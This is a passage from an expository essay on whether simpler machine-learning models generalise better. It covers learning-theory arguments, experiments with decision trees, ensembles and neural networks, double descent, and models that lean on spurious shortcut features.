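Counting the models tried is also harder than it sounds, because a typical learning program uses the data to choose what to try next. The 5,000 models it tried were therefore not fixed in advance, and with slightly different data it would have tried others. A strict guarantee has to cover every model the search might have reached, which can mean counting the whole class.

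### No free lunch

Domingos's broadest argument draws on the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method is better than every other on all possible problems. A tiny example is enough to see why. Suppose there are only four possible cases, each with the answer yes or no. The training data contain two of them, and both answers are yes. Model A predicts yes for all four cases. Model B predicts yes for the two training cases and no for the other two. Both fit the training data perfectly, and A is simpler. There are four possibilities for the two unseen cases:

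| True answers | A gets right | B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 2 | 0 |
| Yes, no | 1 | 1 |
| No, yes | 1 | 1 |
| No, no | 0 | 2 |

Each model averages one right answer out of two. Domingos concludes that for every domain where the simpler model is more accurate, there is another where it is less accurate, so the second razor can't be true in general.

This argument also counts against choosing models by how well they fit the training data, which Domingos would want to keep. A model that got both training cases wrong would also average one right answer out of two on the unseen cases. Wolpert proved in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* (1992) that reasoning alone, without assumptions about the world, cannot justify any link between fitting the training data and doing well on other cases. Nobody concludes that we should stop choosing models by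 how well they fit, so the theorem is no reason to stop choosing them by simplicity either, if simplicity works on the problems people actually have.

The average in the table also depends on treating all four rows as equally likely. If similar cases usually have the same answer, the top row is more likely than the bottom one, and A is the better choice. Webb sees no way for a model's length to bear on its quality unless the world itself is simple. A defender of the second razor therefore needs evidence about real problems.

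### Can learning theory justify simplicity after all?

Later philosophers have mostly agreed with Domingos about the PAC argument. The theorem of Blumer and colleagues gives a guarantee for "Occam algorithms", which find short models that fit the data. In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, Daniel Herrmann (2020) proved a similar guarantee for an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which picks from a small set of complicated models. If the theorem of Blumer and colleagues justified preferring simple models, Herrmann's would justify preferring complicated ones.

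*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a reply to Herrmann, objects that his Anti-Occam algorithm is ill-posed but agrees with his conclusion that the original theorem gives us no reason to believe simpler models. It partly blames "decorative prose", the remarks about grand themes that authors use to introduce technical results. Computer scientists know not to hold such remarks to the standard of the proofs, but philosophers who read the papers may not.

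Sterkenburg, a philosopher of science, thinks learning theory can justify a more modest rule, which applies to classes of models and measures their simplicity by VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis). The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points (not all in a row) in all eight ways, but they can't do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. The class sign(sin(ax)) has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension. Unlike description length, VC dimension doesn't depend on how we write down the individual models.

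If the VC dimension of a class is finite, then given enough data, the training error of every model in it is probably close to its true error. The lower the dimension, the fewer cases this takes. If the dimension is infinite, no amount of data gives such a guarantee. Sterkenburg therefore argues that anyone who wants training error to be a reliable guide should express what they know about the problem as a class with a low VC dimension, as far as their knowledge allows.

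The last condition matters because a class with only one model has a VC dimension of 0 and an excellent guarantee, but if that model is wrong half the time, we only get an accurate estimate of a high error rate. Total error is the error of the best model in the class plus the extra error from failing to find that model. A simpler class reduces the extra error but may increase the best model's error. We need knowledge of the subject to judge whether a small class still contains a good model, and Sterkenburg accepts Domingos's point that the theory can't supply this knowledge.

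Often nobody knows enough to choose a single class. Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel also titled *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, therefore defends structural risk minimisation, a method that searches several classes and penalises each model according to the class it comes from. To see how it works, we can use a version of the earlier bound for models that don't fit perfectly. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap between training error and true error is, for every model in the set,

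gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

Suppose there are 10,000 training cases, a small set of 2²⁰ models and a large set of 2²⁰⁰, and we allow a 5% risk that the bounds fail, divided equally between the sets. The gap between training error and true error is then at most 3.0 percentage points for the small set and 8.5 for the large one. If the best model in the small set has a training error of 12% and the best in the large set has 8%, adding the gaps gives 15.0% and 16.5%. The method picks the model from the small set, although it fits the training data worse. If the best model in the large set had a training error of 6%, its total would be 14.5%, and the method would pick it instead.

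When training errors are equal, this method always chooses the model from the smaller set, just as the second razor would. Sterkenburg argues that the justification neither assumes that the truth is simple nor reduces to a taste for simplicity. But the million-leaf trees are still a problem, because the guarantees would be equally valid if we made them the small set and put all the short rules in the large one. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the method depends on the initial choice of classes. Experts can rule models out before the data arrive, so their knowledge can shrink the set just as a size limit does. Domingos proposed using such constraints instead of the razor.

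Modern neural networks have revived the second razor in almost its original form. They often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new cases, which researchers call benign interpolation. The classical bounds can't explain this. A network with a million 32-bit parameters is one of 2^32,000,000 possible networks. With 50,000 training images, our first formula gives an upper bound of about 444 on the error rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

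A popular explanation is that training tends to find a simple network among all those that fit the data perfectly, and that simple networks generalise better. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object that this applies the word "simplicity" to individual models, such as those with small weights or short descriptions. The classical theorems are about classes of models, and no theorem links these properties of a single model to good generalisation. The explanation may be right, but the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle. Domingos made much the same complaint about the PAC argument almost three decades earlier.

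### Why choose one model at all?

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski doubts that choosing theories by simplicity promotes good decisions. He would usually keep all the theories that fit the evidence and look for an action that turns out tolerably well whichever is right.

Two models might be equally accurate on a hospital's past records but disagree about a new group of patients. For example, the simple model might predict that treatment A would cure 90 out of 100 and treatment B would cure 80, while the complex model predicts 40 for A and 75 for B. If the hospital breaks the tie by simplicity, it will choose A, and if the complex model is right, A will cure 35 fewer patients than B would have. If the hospital chooses B, it will cure at most 10 fewer than it would have with A, whichever model is right. A cautious hospital would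 choose B without deciding which model is true.

This option is not always available. A court or a bank may need one published rule for everyone, and comparing regrets is hard when thousands of models are tied. But where the tied models disagree about only a few cases, a user can treat those cases separately, without a tie-breaker.

### What the critique means for a tie on validation data

A tie on validation data doesn't exactly match either razor. The first requires equal generalisation error, which validation scores only estimate. The second requires equal training error, which tied models may not have. For example, a random forest might be right on 99% of its training cases and 66% of the validation cases, while a short rule list is right on 67% and 66%. The forest's validation score already reflects any overfitting, so counting the 33-point drop against it would penalise it twice.

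Learning theory gives the second razor little support here. Suppose we compare 20 trained models on 1,000 validation cases that were not used in training. The models were fixed before we used these cases, so |H| is 20, even if each model has a million parameters. With δ = 0.05, the gap formula gives a limit of 5.8 points, compared with 4.3 for a single model and 7.3 for a thousand. The limit depends on how many models we compare and is the same for the simplest and the most complex of them.

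The first razor is easier to defend. If two models have the same validation score and we have no other information about their accuracy, either could be the better one. By choosing the simpler one, we lose no accuracy on average and get a model that is easier to understand. But the one-standard-error rule can choose a simple model that scored slightly worse. We should then expect to lose some accuracy on average, and we can't use the first razor to decide whether the gain in understanding is worth it.

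When validation data are scarce, other information about accuracy matters more. With 100 cases, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 85% of the time has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so two tied models may differ substantially in true accuracy. Suppose a bank has found, on similar data, that the smaller of two tied models turned out better 60% of the time. The bank would be sensible to favour the smaller model again, but it would be relying on its own track record, and a bank with the opposite experience should favour the larger one.

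Domingos's point about search matters most when a team has compared many candidates. Suppose the team tries 100 forests with different settings, each with a true accuracy of 85%. On 1,000 validation cases, each score has a standard error of 1.1 points. If the scores were independent, the best would average about 87.8% through luck alone. In practice, forests tested on the same cases tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller. If the team also tried one rule list, chosen beforehand, and it scored 87.8% too, the tie would be misleading because only the forest was selected for its high score.

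The losing scores matter as well as the number of attempts. The winner was probably lucky if the other 99 forests all scored between 82% and 87%, but its score is believable if most of them scored above 87%. The forest's complexity doesn't matter in either case. If the team had tried 100 rule lists and one forest, the same reasoning would have favoured the forest.

Teams also tend to look at the validation scores, adjust their models and try again. After enough rounds, the models begin to fit the validation data, so the validation score becomes partly a training score. The size of the final model is a poor guide to how much adjusting went on, since a three-rule list may be the product of months of tinkering, so the second razor is little help here. If the team has kept some unused test data, it can score both models on that data to see whether they are still tied.

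## Do simpler models predict better in experiments?

Theory suggests that whether the second razor holds depends on the problems people actually have, so researchers have tested it on data. A proper test takes models with equal accuracy on the training data and compares their accuracy on new cases. Some well-known experiments instead compare a simple method with a complex one on new cases, without first matching their training accuracy. This shows how much accuracy people lose by using the simple method, but not how well simplicity works as a tie-breaker.

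### Rules with one feature

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested almost the simplest models that use any data. His program, 1R, builds one rule per feature, which predicts the most common outcome for each value of that feature. It keeps the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data. It divides numerical features into intervals, and nearly every interval must contain several cases with the same outcome, because very narrow intervals would overfit.

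Holte compared 1R with C4, a program that builds full decision trees, on 16 datasets. He trained both on two-thirds of the cases, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results of 25 random splits. The table shows five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Always guessing the commonest outcome | One-feature rule | C4 tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 54.5% | 73.4% | 73.6% |
| Votes in Congress | 61.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
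| Breast cancer | 70.3% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Glass fragments | 35.5% | 53.8% | 63.2% |
| Chess endgames | 52.2% | 67.6% | 99.2% |

The rules were 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the trees on average, or 3.1 points without the chess data and a soybean disease dataset. The trees were more accurate on all 16 datasets, although people often cite the study in favour of simplicity because the gap is so small. If the methods were equally good, the trees would win on all 16 about once in 65,000 tries, or somewhat more often in practice, because two of the datasets are altered versions of others.

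Someone building a model from one of these datasets could easily have missed the difference. A third of the heart disease data is 101 cases, so each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 4.4 points. A three-point gap would often look like a tie, and always breaking such ties in favour of the one-feature rule would lose a little accuracy on average.

Holte also asked whether 1R was choosing the wrong feature. He used the test answers to pick the best rule for each split, and found that its accuracy averaged 2.1 points below C4's, or 0.3 points without the chess data. This is the most that a better way of choosing among the rules could achieve, and it overstates how good the rules are, because the best of up to 36 rules on a small test set scores well partly by luck.

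The trees were also simpler to use than they looked. Their longest paths averaged 6.6 tests, but classifying a case took only 2.3 on average. So for many of these problems, the choice was between checking one feature and checking two or three.

Holte also reproduces results from Buntine and Niblett that seem to favour simplicity more directly. They built trees in four ways on 12 datasets. On nine of them, ranking the four methods by error gave the same order as ranking them by number of leaves, and the smallest trees were the most accurate. But a method that chooses uninformative tests needs more of them to separate the cases, so the large trees may have been inaccurate because their tests were bad. Neither comparison matched the models on training error or on held-out error.

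### Trees that fit the training data perfectly

Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, matched models on training error by considering only decision trees that made no training errors. They used an artificial problem with five yes-or-no features, A, B, X, Y and Z, which allow 32 possible cases. The right answer is yes if A and B are both true, or if X, Y and Z are all true. A tree needs at least eight tests to get every case right.

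In each of 100 trials, they picked 20 cases for training and used a parallel computer to build every tree that classified all 20 correctly, leaving out trees with pointless tests. This often produced thousands of trees. They then measured each tree's error on the other 12 cases.

Average error rose steadily with tree size from seven tests to 16, as the second razor predicts. But trees with five tests were more accurate on average than trees with four, and trees with seven were more accurate than trees with six. The smallest trees that fitted the training data were too small for the problem.

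In another 1,000 trials, the researchers compared pairs of trees of different sizes. The smaller tree was more often the better one, and its advantage generally grew with the difference in size. The smallest tree was also a better choice than a random tree that was larger by any fixed number of tests. However, choosing a tree based on the size of the smallest one worked better still. The smallest tree was the best choice if it had five tests, but if it had six, a random tree with eight tests was more accurate 56% of the time, equally accurate 21% of the time and less accurate 23% of the time.

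Using that policy requires already knowing the problem. When Murphy and Pazzani made the right answer depend on one feature, or on two features both being true, the smallest trees were the most accurate. On a space shuttle landing dataset, error rose with tree size across the whole range. Webb describes a 1995 follow-up by Murphy in which a preference for small trees worked well when the right answer had a simple description, and a preference for larger trees worked well otherwise.

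Murphy and Pazzani still advise people who know nothing about a problem to prefer the simpler tree. A general preference for complexity would be useless, because far too many complex trees fit any small dataset. They think the only reliable way to learn something complex is to have prior knowledge that favours particular complex models. Subject experts might supply such knowledge.

Real datasets have far too many trees to list, so Esmeir and Markovitch sampled them in *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper* (2007). Among sampled trees that fitted the training data perfectly, smaller ones tended to be more accurate on new cases, and the correlation was statistically significant in most of the domains they tried. This is probably the best evidence for the second razor, since it compares models with equal training error on real problems. But a significant correlation can still be weak, and this one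 describes trees drawn from a huge pool, most of which no builder would consider.

In *Anytime Learning of Decision Trees*, Esmeir and Markovitch (2007) also turned the preference for small trees into a learning method. For each feature, their program samples trees that start with that feature and fit the data, then uses the samples to estimate how small such a tree could be. It picks the feature with the smallest estimate and repeats the process further down the tree. On several hard problems, the program produced significantly better trees when it had more time to search for small ones.

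### Adding branches where there are no data

Webb compared pairs of trees that gave the same answer on every training case, a stricter match than equal training error. One tree in each pair was about 50% larger than the other.

Webb made the larger tree by adding branches to the smaller one. A decision tree divides the space of possible cases into boxes and gives each box an answer, and some boxes extend into areas with no training cases. Webb's illustration has ten training cases with two measurements, A and B. The three cases with A at 5 or below are positive, and the other seven are negative. C4.5 therefore needs only one test, and it labels every case with a low A as positive, even if B is high, although no training case has both a low A and a high B. But all five training cases with B above 5 are negative, so an unseen case with a low A and a high B resembles the three positive cases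 on A and the five negative cases on B.

Webb's program scores the evidence for each label by (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of training cases that are similar in the relevant respect and P is the number of those with the label. Three out of three scores 4/5, and five out of five scores 6/7. The program therefore adds a test on B and relabels the corner as negative, without affecting any training case.

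Webb tried this on 13 datasets, splitting each 100 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. C4.5 produces a full tree and a pruned one, which leaves out branches that seem not to help, and Webb added branches to both. The extra branches significantly improved accuracy in 15 of the 26 comparisons and significantly reduced it in two. The gains were small, at most 1.6 percentage points. Both losses were on the same thyroid dataset, where accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.46%. The 100 test sets for each dataset overlap, so the significance tests overstate the evidence somewhat, but average accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 datasets.

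Webb's figures also show what happened when C4.5 removed branches. In the table, the number of nodes counts both tests and leaves.

| Dataset | Full tree | Pruned tree | Pruned tree with Webb's branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 70.2% (165 nodes) | 72.2% (112 nodes) | 72.8% (164 nodes) |
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | 72.8% (67 nodes) | 74.1% (45 nodes) | 74.8% (68 nodes) |
| Credit rating | 82.2% (118 nodes) | 84.1% (51 nodes) | 84.6% (78 nodes) |

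On the diabetes dataset, removing a third of the tree's nodes raised accuracy by 2 points, and adding about as many back in other places raised it by another 0.6. The first and last trees are almost the same size, yet the last is 2.6 points more accurate. Size was a poorer guide to accuracy here than whether there was evidence for each branch. Webb says that his results don't support complexity for its own sake and don't count against pruning.

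This also explains how Webb can disagree with Esmeir and Markovitch although both compared trees with equal training error. In a random sample of trees that fit the data, most of the extra branches in the larger trees have little evidence behind them, whereas Webb added only branches supported by some evidence. Picking the smaller of two trees may work well when their sizes are all a person knows, but anyone who knows why the larger one has its extra branches should use that knowledge.

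Webb later found that the extra branches reduced error mostly by reducing variance, which is the part of the error that comes from predictions changing when the training sample changes. This is the opposite of what people usually expect from a more complex model.

### Complexity or the number of models tried?

Zahálka and Zelezný (2011), in *An Experimental Test of Occam's Razor in Classification*, used 30 datasets to test Domingos's claim that overfitting comes from the number of models tried and not from their complexity. Their models were polynomials, which can include squares, products and higher powers of the features. The results supported his claim at the 5% significance level, and the researchers concluded that these results refute the second razor.

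They also warn that the complexity of the models and the number tried are hard to separate. Suppose a dataset has ten yes-or-no features. Only 20 rules have the form "predict yes if this feature is true" or "predict yes if it is false", so trying more than 20 rules means allowing more complex ones. An experimenter can limit the search to 20 models in both a simple class and a complex one, but 20 covers all of the simple class and almost none of the complex one. A learning program would never try so few models from a complex class. The result therefore supports Domingos about the cause of overfitting, but complexity may remain a useful warning sign when nobody recorded how many models a program tried.

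### Why do ensembles predict well?

Ensembles are a persistent problem for the view that simpler models predict better, if simplicity is measured by size. Bagging combines trees trained on random resamples of the data, as a random forest does. Boosting builds models one after another, giving more weight to the cases that earlier models got wrong, and then adds up their weighted predictions. Either method produces a model much larger than any of its parts. Five trees that each test a single, different feature can require 32 leaves when written as one tree.

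In *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles*, Elder (2003) describes how he and a colleague ran five learning methods on six public datasets and combined them in four ways. All four combinations came close to the best single method on each dataset, although nobody could have known beforehand which method that would be. On a credit-scoring problem, average error fell as he combined more types of model, and the combination of all five beat the best single one. Both comparisons used held-out error, without matching the models on training error.

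Elder's defence of the razor is that we should measure complexity by how a method behaves. He uses generalised degrees of freedom, a measure that Jianming Ye introduced in 1998. To calculate it, one adds a little random noise to the recorded outcomes, rebuilds the model, and sees how far each prediction moves with its own outcome. After many repetitions, one adds up the sensitivities:

GDF = Σ ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ

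Here yᵢ is the recorded outcome for case i and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for it. If a model memorises 100 cases, changing the outcome of any case changes its prediction by the same amount, so the GDF is 100. If a model always predicts the average of the 100 outcomes, the prediction changes by only a hundredth of that amount, so the GDF is 1. For ordinary linear regression, the GDF equals the number of terms in the equation.

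Elder tested this on 100 noisy points from a surface that a tree with four splits can describe exactly. The GDF grew by about 3.67 per split for single trees and by 3.05 per split allowed in each component tree for a bag of five, so the bag was about a sixth less complex than a single tree. At four splits, the single tree behaves roughly like a linear equation with 15 terms and the bag like one with 12. Each tree in the bag trains on a resample that leaves out some of the cases, so a change in one outcome affects only some of the trees, and averaging reduces the effect further.

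The measure also reflects how much the program searched. When Elder added eight irrelevant inputs, GDF rose to 4.96 for the single tree and 4.15 for the bag. A final tree that uses only the two real inputs looks the same whether or not the program also tried the other eight, but the procedure's GDF is higher if it did. Elder also cites the winning model in a 2001 data-mining competition, which used only three variables. The program had 140,000 to choose from and only 2,000 cases, so the model's small size was very weak evidence about its risk of overfitting.

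This reply defends the razor only in a weaker form. Elder measured GDF on one synthetic problem, with bagging but not boosting. More importantly, GDF measures how readily a method follows noise, which is close to measuring its tendency to overfit. Saying that methods with a low GDF overfit less is therefore nearly a truism, and it does not support a rule that counts leaves or features. A low GDF also does not make a bag of trees any easier to read, so the first razor gives no reason to prefer it.

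### Double descent

The success of large neural networks made the question more pressing. In the classical picture, error on new cases follows a U-shaped curve as models become more flexible, falling at first and then rising as they start to overfit. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that the error can fall again. It peaks around the point where the model is just flexible enough to fit the training data perfectly, then drops, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They found this pattern, called double descent, in neural networks, decision trees and ensembles. Others later pointed out that researchers had seen similar curves decades before.

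Part of the explanation is how training selects among perfect fits. A model with only just enough parameters may have a single perfect fit, which may have to swing wildly between the points. With many more parameters, there are many perfect fits, and some are smooth. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss linear models, where the usual training method finds the fit with the smallest weights. Suppose the data require only that two weights add up to 2. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, −8) both work, but their sums of squares are 2 and 164, so training that starts from zero ends at (1, 1).

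Another set of experiments showed that a network's size doesn't limit what it can learn in the way the classical picture assumes. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the training images random labels, so there was no pattern to learn. Standard networks still fitted the labels almost perfectly, but failed on new images. With the real labels, the same networks did well on both the training images and new ones. The researchers also switched off the usual techniques for discouraging complexity, and accuracy on new images dropped only slightly. Networks that can memorise random labels therefore don't just memorise when there is a real pattern to find.

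Some statisticians have responded to double descent much as Elder responded to the problem of ensembles, by measuring complexity differently. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Alicia Curth and colleagues (2023) used the effective number of parameters instead of the raw number. For several methods, including trees and ensembles, the second descent disappeared and the ordinary U-shape returned. Curth and colleagues did not study deep neural networks, where the puzzle arose, so it remains unresolved for those models.

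### How can a large network compute a simple function?

The number of parameters in a network doesn't determine how complicated a function it computes. The equation y = w₁x + w₂x + … + w₁₀₀₀x has 1,000 parameters, but it is only a straight line whose slope is the sum of the weights, and different weights with the same sum give the same line. The function sign(sin(ax)) has only one parameter, yet it can be as complicated as we like.

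Many networks also reach simple functions more easily than complex ones. For example, a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, might answer yes if ax₁ + bx₂ + c is above zero. If a, b and c can each be 1 or −1, there are eight possible settings. Three make the unit always answer no, and one makes it always answer yes. A setting picked at random will therefore produce a function that ignores its inputs half the time, although only two of the 16 possible functions on these inputs do so.

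Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied this preference in a larger system in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), published in a journal in 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Their networks had seven yes-or-no inputs, which allow 128 cases and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They measured a function's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten the list of its 128 answers. A function that always answers yes compresses to almost nothing, while a typical random function hardly compresses.

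When the researchers set the network's weights at random, simple functions turned up far more often than complex ones. They could weaken this preference by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The two main versions of the network had the same layers and number of parameters, so neither was simpler in the sense of being smaller.

They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 cases until neither made errors, and tested them on the other 64. The two therefore had equal training error, as the second razor requires. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 training cases perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance. The network with the stronger bias toward simple functions did much better than the other when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

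In the network with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. To keep complex functions from dominating, the probability of each one has to halve with every extra bit. In the network with the strong preference, the probabilities fell at about this rate, so each level of complexity had a similar total probability. In the network with the weaker preference, they fell more slowly, and it usually ended up with a function more complex than the right one.

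The researchers also tried discarding every function above a set limit on complexity. With the random learner, error on new cases rose steadily as they raised the limit beyond the complexity of the correct function. Raising the limit made little difference with the strongly biased network, because it rarely produced a complicated function when a simple one would fit.

This clean experiment shows only that a preference for simplicity helps when the truth is simple, as Murphy and Pazzani had found with decision trees. Mingard and colleagues likewise attribute the success of neural networks to this preference combined with structured data. Whether a bank's loan records or a hospital's infection rates have that structure has to be established separately.

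In this experiment, the simplicity is in the function the network computes, and the number of parameters doesn't measure it. A builder who breaks a tie by rejecting a network because it has a million weights may be rejecting the simpler function.

More recent evidence on network size is limited. *Global cycling of dissolved organic carbon between seawater and sediments* (2026) used neural networks in ocean chemistry and found that networks with more hyperparameters (settings that builders choose) predicted less well. It concludes that Occam's razor holds for AI models. One application can't support such a general conclusion, and because the networks differed in accuracy, the result doesn't show how to choose between equally accurate ones.

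### Models tied on held-out data

Murphy and Pazzani, Webb, Esmeir and Markovitch, and Mingard and colleagues all compare models with matched training error, while Holte and Elder compare models without matching them. A direct test of the tie-breaking rule would collect many pairs of models with equal validation scores, test both models in each pair on a large set of new cases, and count how often the simpler one predicted better.

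Without such a test, we can still work out how much past experience should matter after a tie. Leaving out the chess and soybean data, Holte's trees beat his one-feature rules by 3.1 points on average, and the gap varied between datasets with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. Suppose a builder faces a similar problem and finds that a tree and a one-feature rule have exactly the same validation score. If the true gaps follow a bell curve, the gap we should still expect is

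3.1 × v / (v + 2.7²)

where v is the square of the standard error of the measured gap. If the models disagree about who is right on 20% of 100 validation cases, the standard error is about 4.5 points, and we should still expect the tree to be 2.3 points better. With 10,000 cases, the standard error is 0.45 points and the expected gap is less than 0.1. A tie on a small validation set therefore leaves most of the builder's earlier expectations in place, whichever model they favour, and a tie on a large one makes them almost irrelevant.

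That calculation assumes that future cases come from the same source as the validation data. This matters for Webb's trees because the larger and smaller trees in each pair disagree only in regions that had no training cases, and a random validation set will contain few cases from those regions too. The two trees can therefore have nearly the same validation score and still give opposite answers about an unusual patient. If a hospital starts to see many such patients, one tree will be more accurate than the other, but we can't tell which from the validation scores. The simpler model may even be the worse choice. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when a simple model does well on a hard problem, even on held-out data, it is probably relying on a shortcut that will fail elsewhere.

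## Why would the simplest model rely on a feature experts reject?

A shortcut can make a model smaller because it may carry information about several causes in a single input. Suppose a factory wants to predict how much each machine will cost to repair. The cost depends equally on wear to the bearings, belt and motor, and a sensor measures each with some error. The factory also records how many spare parts technicians have already ordered for each machine. Technicians order more parts for machines that look worn, so the number of parts roughly follows the total wear.

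Suppose the three kinds of wear vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and the repair cost is their sum. Suppose also that each sensor's error has a variance of 1/3 and the error in the parts count has a variance of 1. One sensor then explains 25% of the variation in cost, two explain 50%, and all three explain 75%. The parts count alone also explains 75%. The model that uses only the parts count therefore ties with the model that uses all three sensors, and anyone who breaks the tie by simplicity will choose the parts count.

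The factory's engineers would reject that model. Ordering parts doesn't wear out a machine, and the factory wants the model so that technicians can stop inspecting machines. Once they stop, they will order no parts in advance, and the model will predict a cheap repair for every machine. The validation score doesn't reveal this, because the validation cases come from the same records and technicians had inspected those machines too. Shuffling the parts column would show that the model relies on it, but not that parts orders will soon stop predicting repair costs.

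Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, work out when a stand-in predicts better than a real cause. In their setting, the outcome depends on a hidden cause with weight a and on a cause with weight b that we can measure exactly. The causes are independent and, in the simplest case, each has a variance of 1. We can't see the hidden cause, but we have a proxy for it, which equals the hidden cause plus noise with variance s. If a model may use only one feature, the proxy is the better choice whenever

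a²/b² > 1 + s

With a = 2, b = 1 and s = 0.5, the left side is 4 and the right side is 1.5, so the model uses the proxy, even though changing the proxy would not affect the outcome. A strict limit on the number of features therefore favours proxies for important unmeasured causes.

### Counting the bits

Marty and colleagues use description length to predict when a learner will rely on a spurious feature. They give each model a total cost:

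total bits = bits for the model + N × excess bits per case

Here N is the number of training cases, and the excess is the average number of extra bits per answer when we encode the answers with the model instead of the true probabilities. We count the bits that describe the model only once, but we count the excess for every case, so its total grows with N.

For example, a spurious model might take 50 bits to write down and 0.30 excess bits per case, while a sound model takes 250 bits and 0.10 per case. With 500 cases, the spurious model has the lower total, at 200 bits against 300. With 5,000 cases, the sound model does, at 750 bits against 1,550. The sound model takes 200 more bits to write down but saves 0.20 bits per case, so it has the lower total once there are more than 200/0.20 = 1,000 cases.

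Now suppose that the models are tied, each with an excess of 0.10 bits per case. The sound model still takes 200 more bits to describe, and its excess is no longer lower, so the spurious model has the smaller total at every N. With a million cases, the totals are 100,050 bits for the spurious model and 100,250 for the sound one. More data of the same kind will never correct the choice. Even if the spurious model's excess were slightly higher, at 0.101 bits per case, the sound model would have the smaller total only above 200,000 cases.

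Data from another source can correct the preference for the spurious model. Suppose a tenth of the cases come from a second factory, where the sound model works as before but the spurious one uses 2.10 excess bits per case. The spurious model's average excess rises to 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 2.10 = 0.30 bits, and the sound model is again preferred above 1,000 cases. Marty and colleagues likewise expect learners to stop using a shortcut sooner when the training data come from more varied sources.

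### Coloured digits and watermarks

To test the formula, Marty and colleagues trained small neural networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. They coloured the digits so that in three-quarters of the images low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the rest the colours were swapped. Colour alone therefore gave the right answer 75% of the time, while the shape of the digit always gave it.

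The researchers estimated the description length of each solution from how quickly a network learned it. For the colour solution, they scrambled everything except colour, trained networks on more and more images, and added up the extra bits that the early, half-trained networks needed. By this measure, a model is simple if a network can learn it from few examples, however many parameters the network has.

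The networks relied on colour when they had few training images and switched to shape when they had more, at about the number of images the formula predicted. The formula implies a sudden switch, but the networks changed gradually. When the researchers made colour less reliable, they switched with fewer images.

In another version of the task, the unreliable cue was the complicated one. The two colour schemes were equally common, so colour was useless by itself. But each image also had a watermark, a column of 32 pixels that showed which scheme applied. There were 50 watermarks for each scheme, and a network that memorised all 100 could work out the answer from the colour, but it would fail on images with new watermarks. Shape was the reliable cue, but it was right only 85% of the time because the researchers had flipped 15% of the answers.

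In this case the preference for simplicity helped, because the networks relied on shape when they had a moderate number of images and used the watermarks only when they had many more. The switch took more images when there were more watermarks to memorise. Collecting more data from the same source eventually made the networks less reliable on images from other sources.

We can see both effects by adding a complicated spurious model to the earlier example, before the tie. The table shows each model's total description length in bits.

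| Training cases | Simple spurious model (50 bits + 0.30 per case) | Sound model (250 bits + 0.10 per case) | Complicated spurious model (1,050 bits + 0.02 per case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 300 | 1,060 |
| 5,000 | 1,550 | 750 | 1,150 |
| 50,000 | 15,050 | 5,250 | 2,050 |

The sound model needs the fewest bits in total when there are between 1,000 and 10,000 cases. If it tied with the complicated spurious model at 0.10 bits per case, it would need 800 fewer bits in total for any number of cases, and breaking the tie by simplicity would be right.

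Across all the variations that Marty and colleagues tried, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. This strongly supports the formula, but only for small networks on artificial images, where each candidate solution used separate features. Real models often blend several partly reliable features. In both versions of the task, one solution was always clearly more accurate than the other, so the experiment did not test the formula's implication that more data can't correct a tie.

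### Networks that ignore the harder feature

Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to learn simple functions. Researchers had mostly used it to explain why networks predict well until Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how much harm it could do in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so a network could get the answer from either half.

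Four standard networks learned to use only the digit. Scrambling the photographs did not change their answers, but scrambling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn from.

The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate. In an artificial dataset, one feature needed a single cut-off and gave the right answer 95% of the time, while each of the others needed six cut-offs but was always right. Networks trained on all the features used only the simple one and were about 95% accurate on new cases. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks reached 100%.

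Shah and colleagues tried many training settings and kept the ones with the best validation accuracy, but this didn't help because none of the candidates used the harder features. Combining several networks didn't help either, since they all ignored the same features. So if a builder trains ten networks and they all rely on one input, their agreement is weak evidence that the input is sound.

Users may not be able to tell from the networks' outputs when the shortcut stops working. In these experiments, a network remained confident even when every harder feature contradicted the simple one. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting how well a model will do on shifted data and found that they failed on datasets with strong spurious correlations. The methods ranked models reasonably well when the groups in the data had no such correlations.

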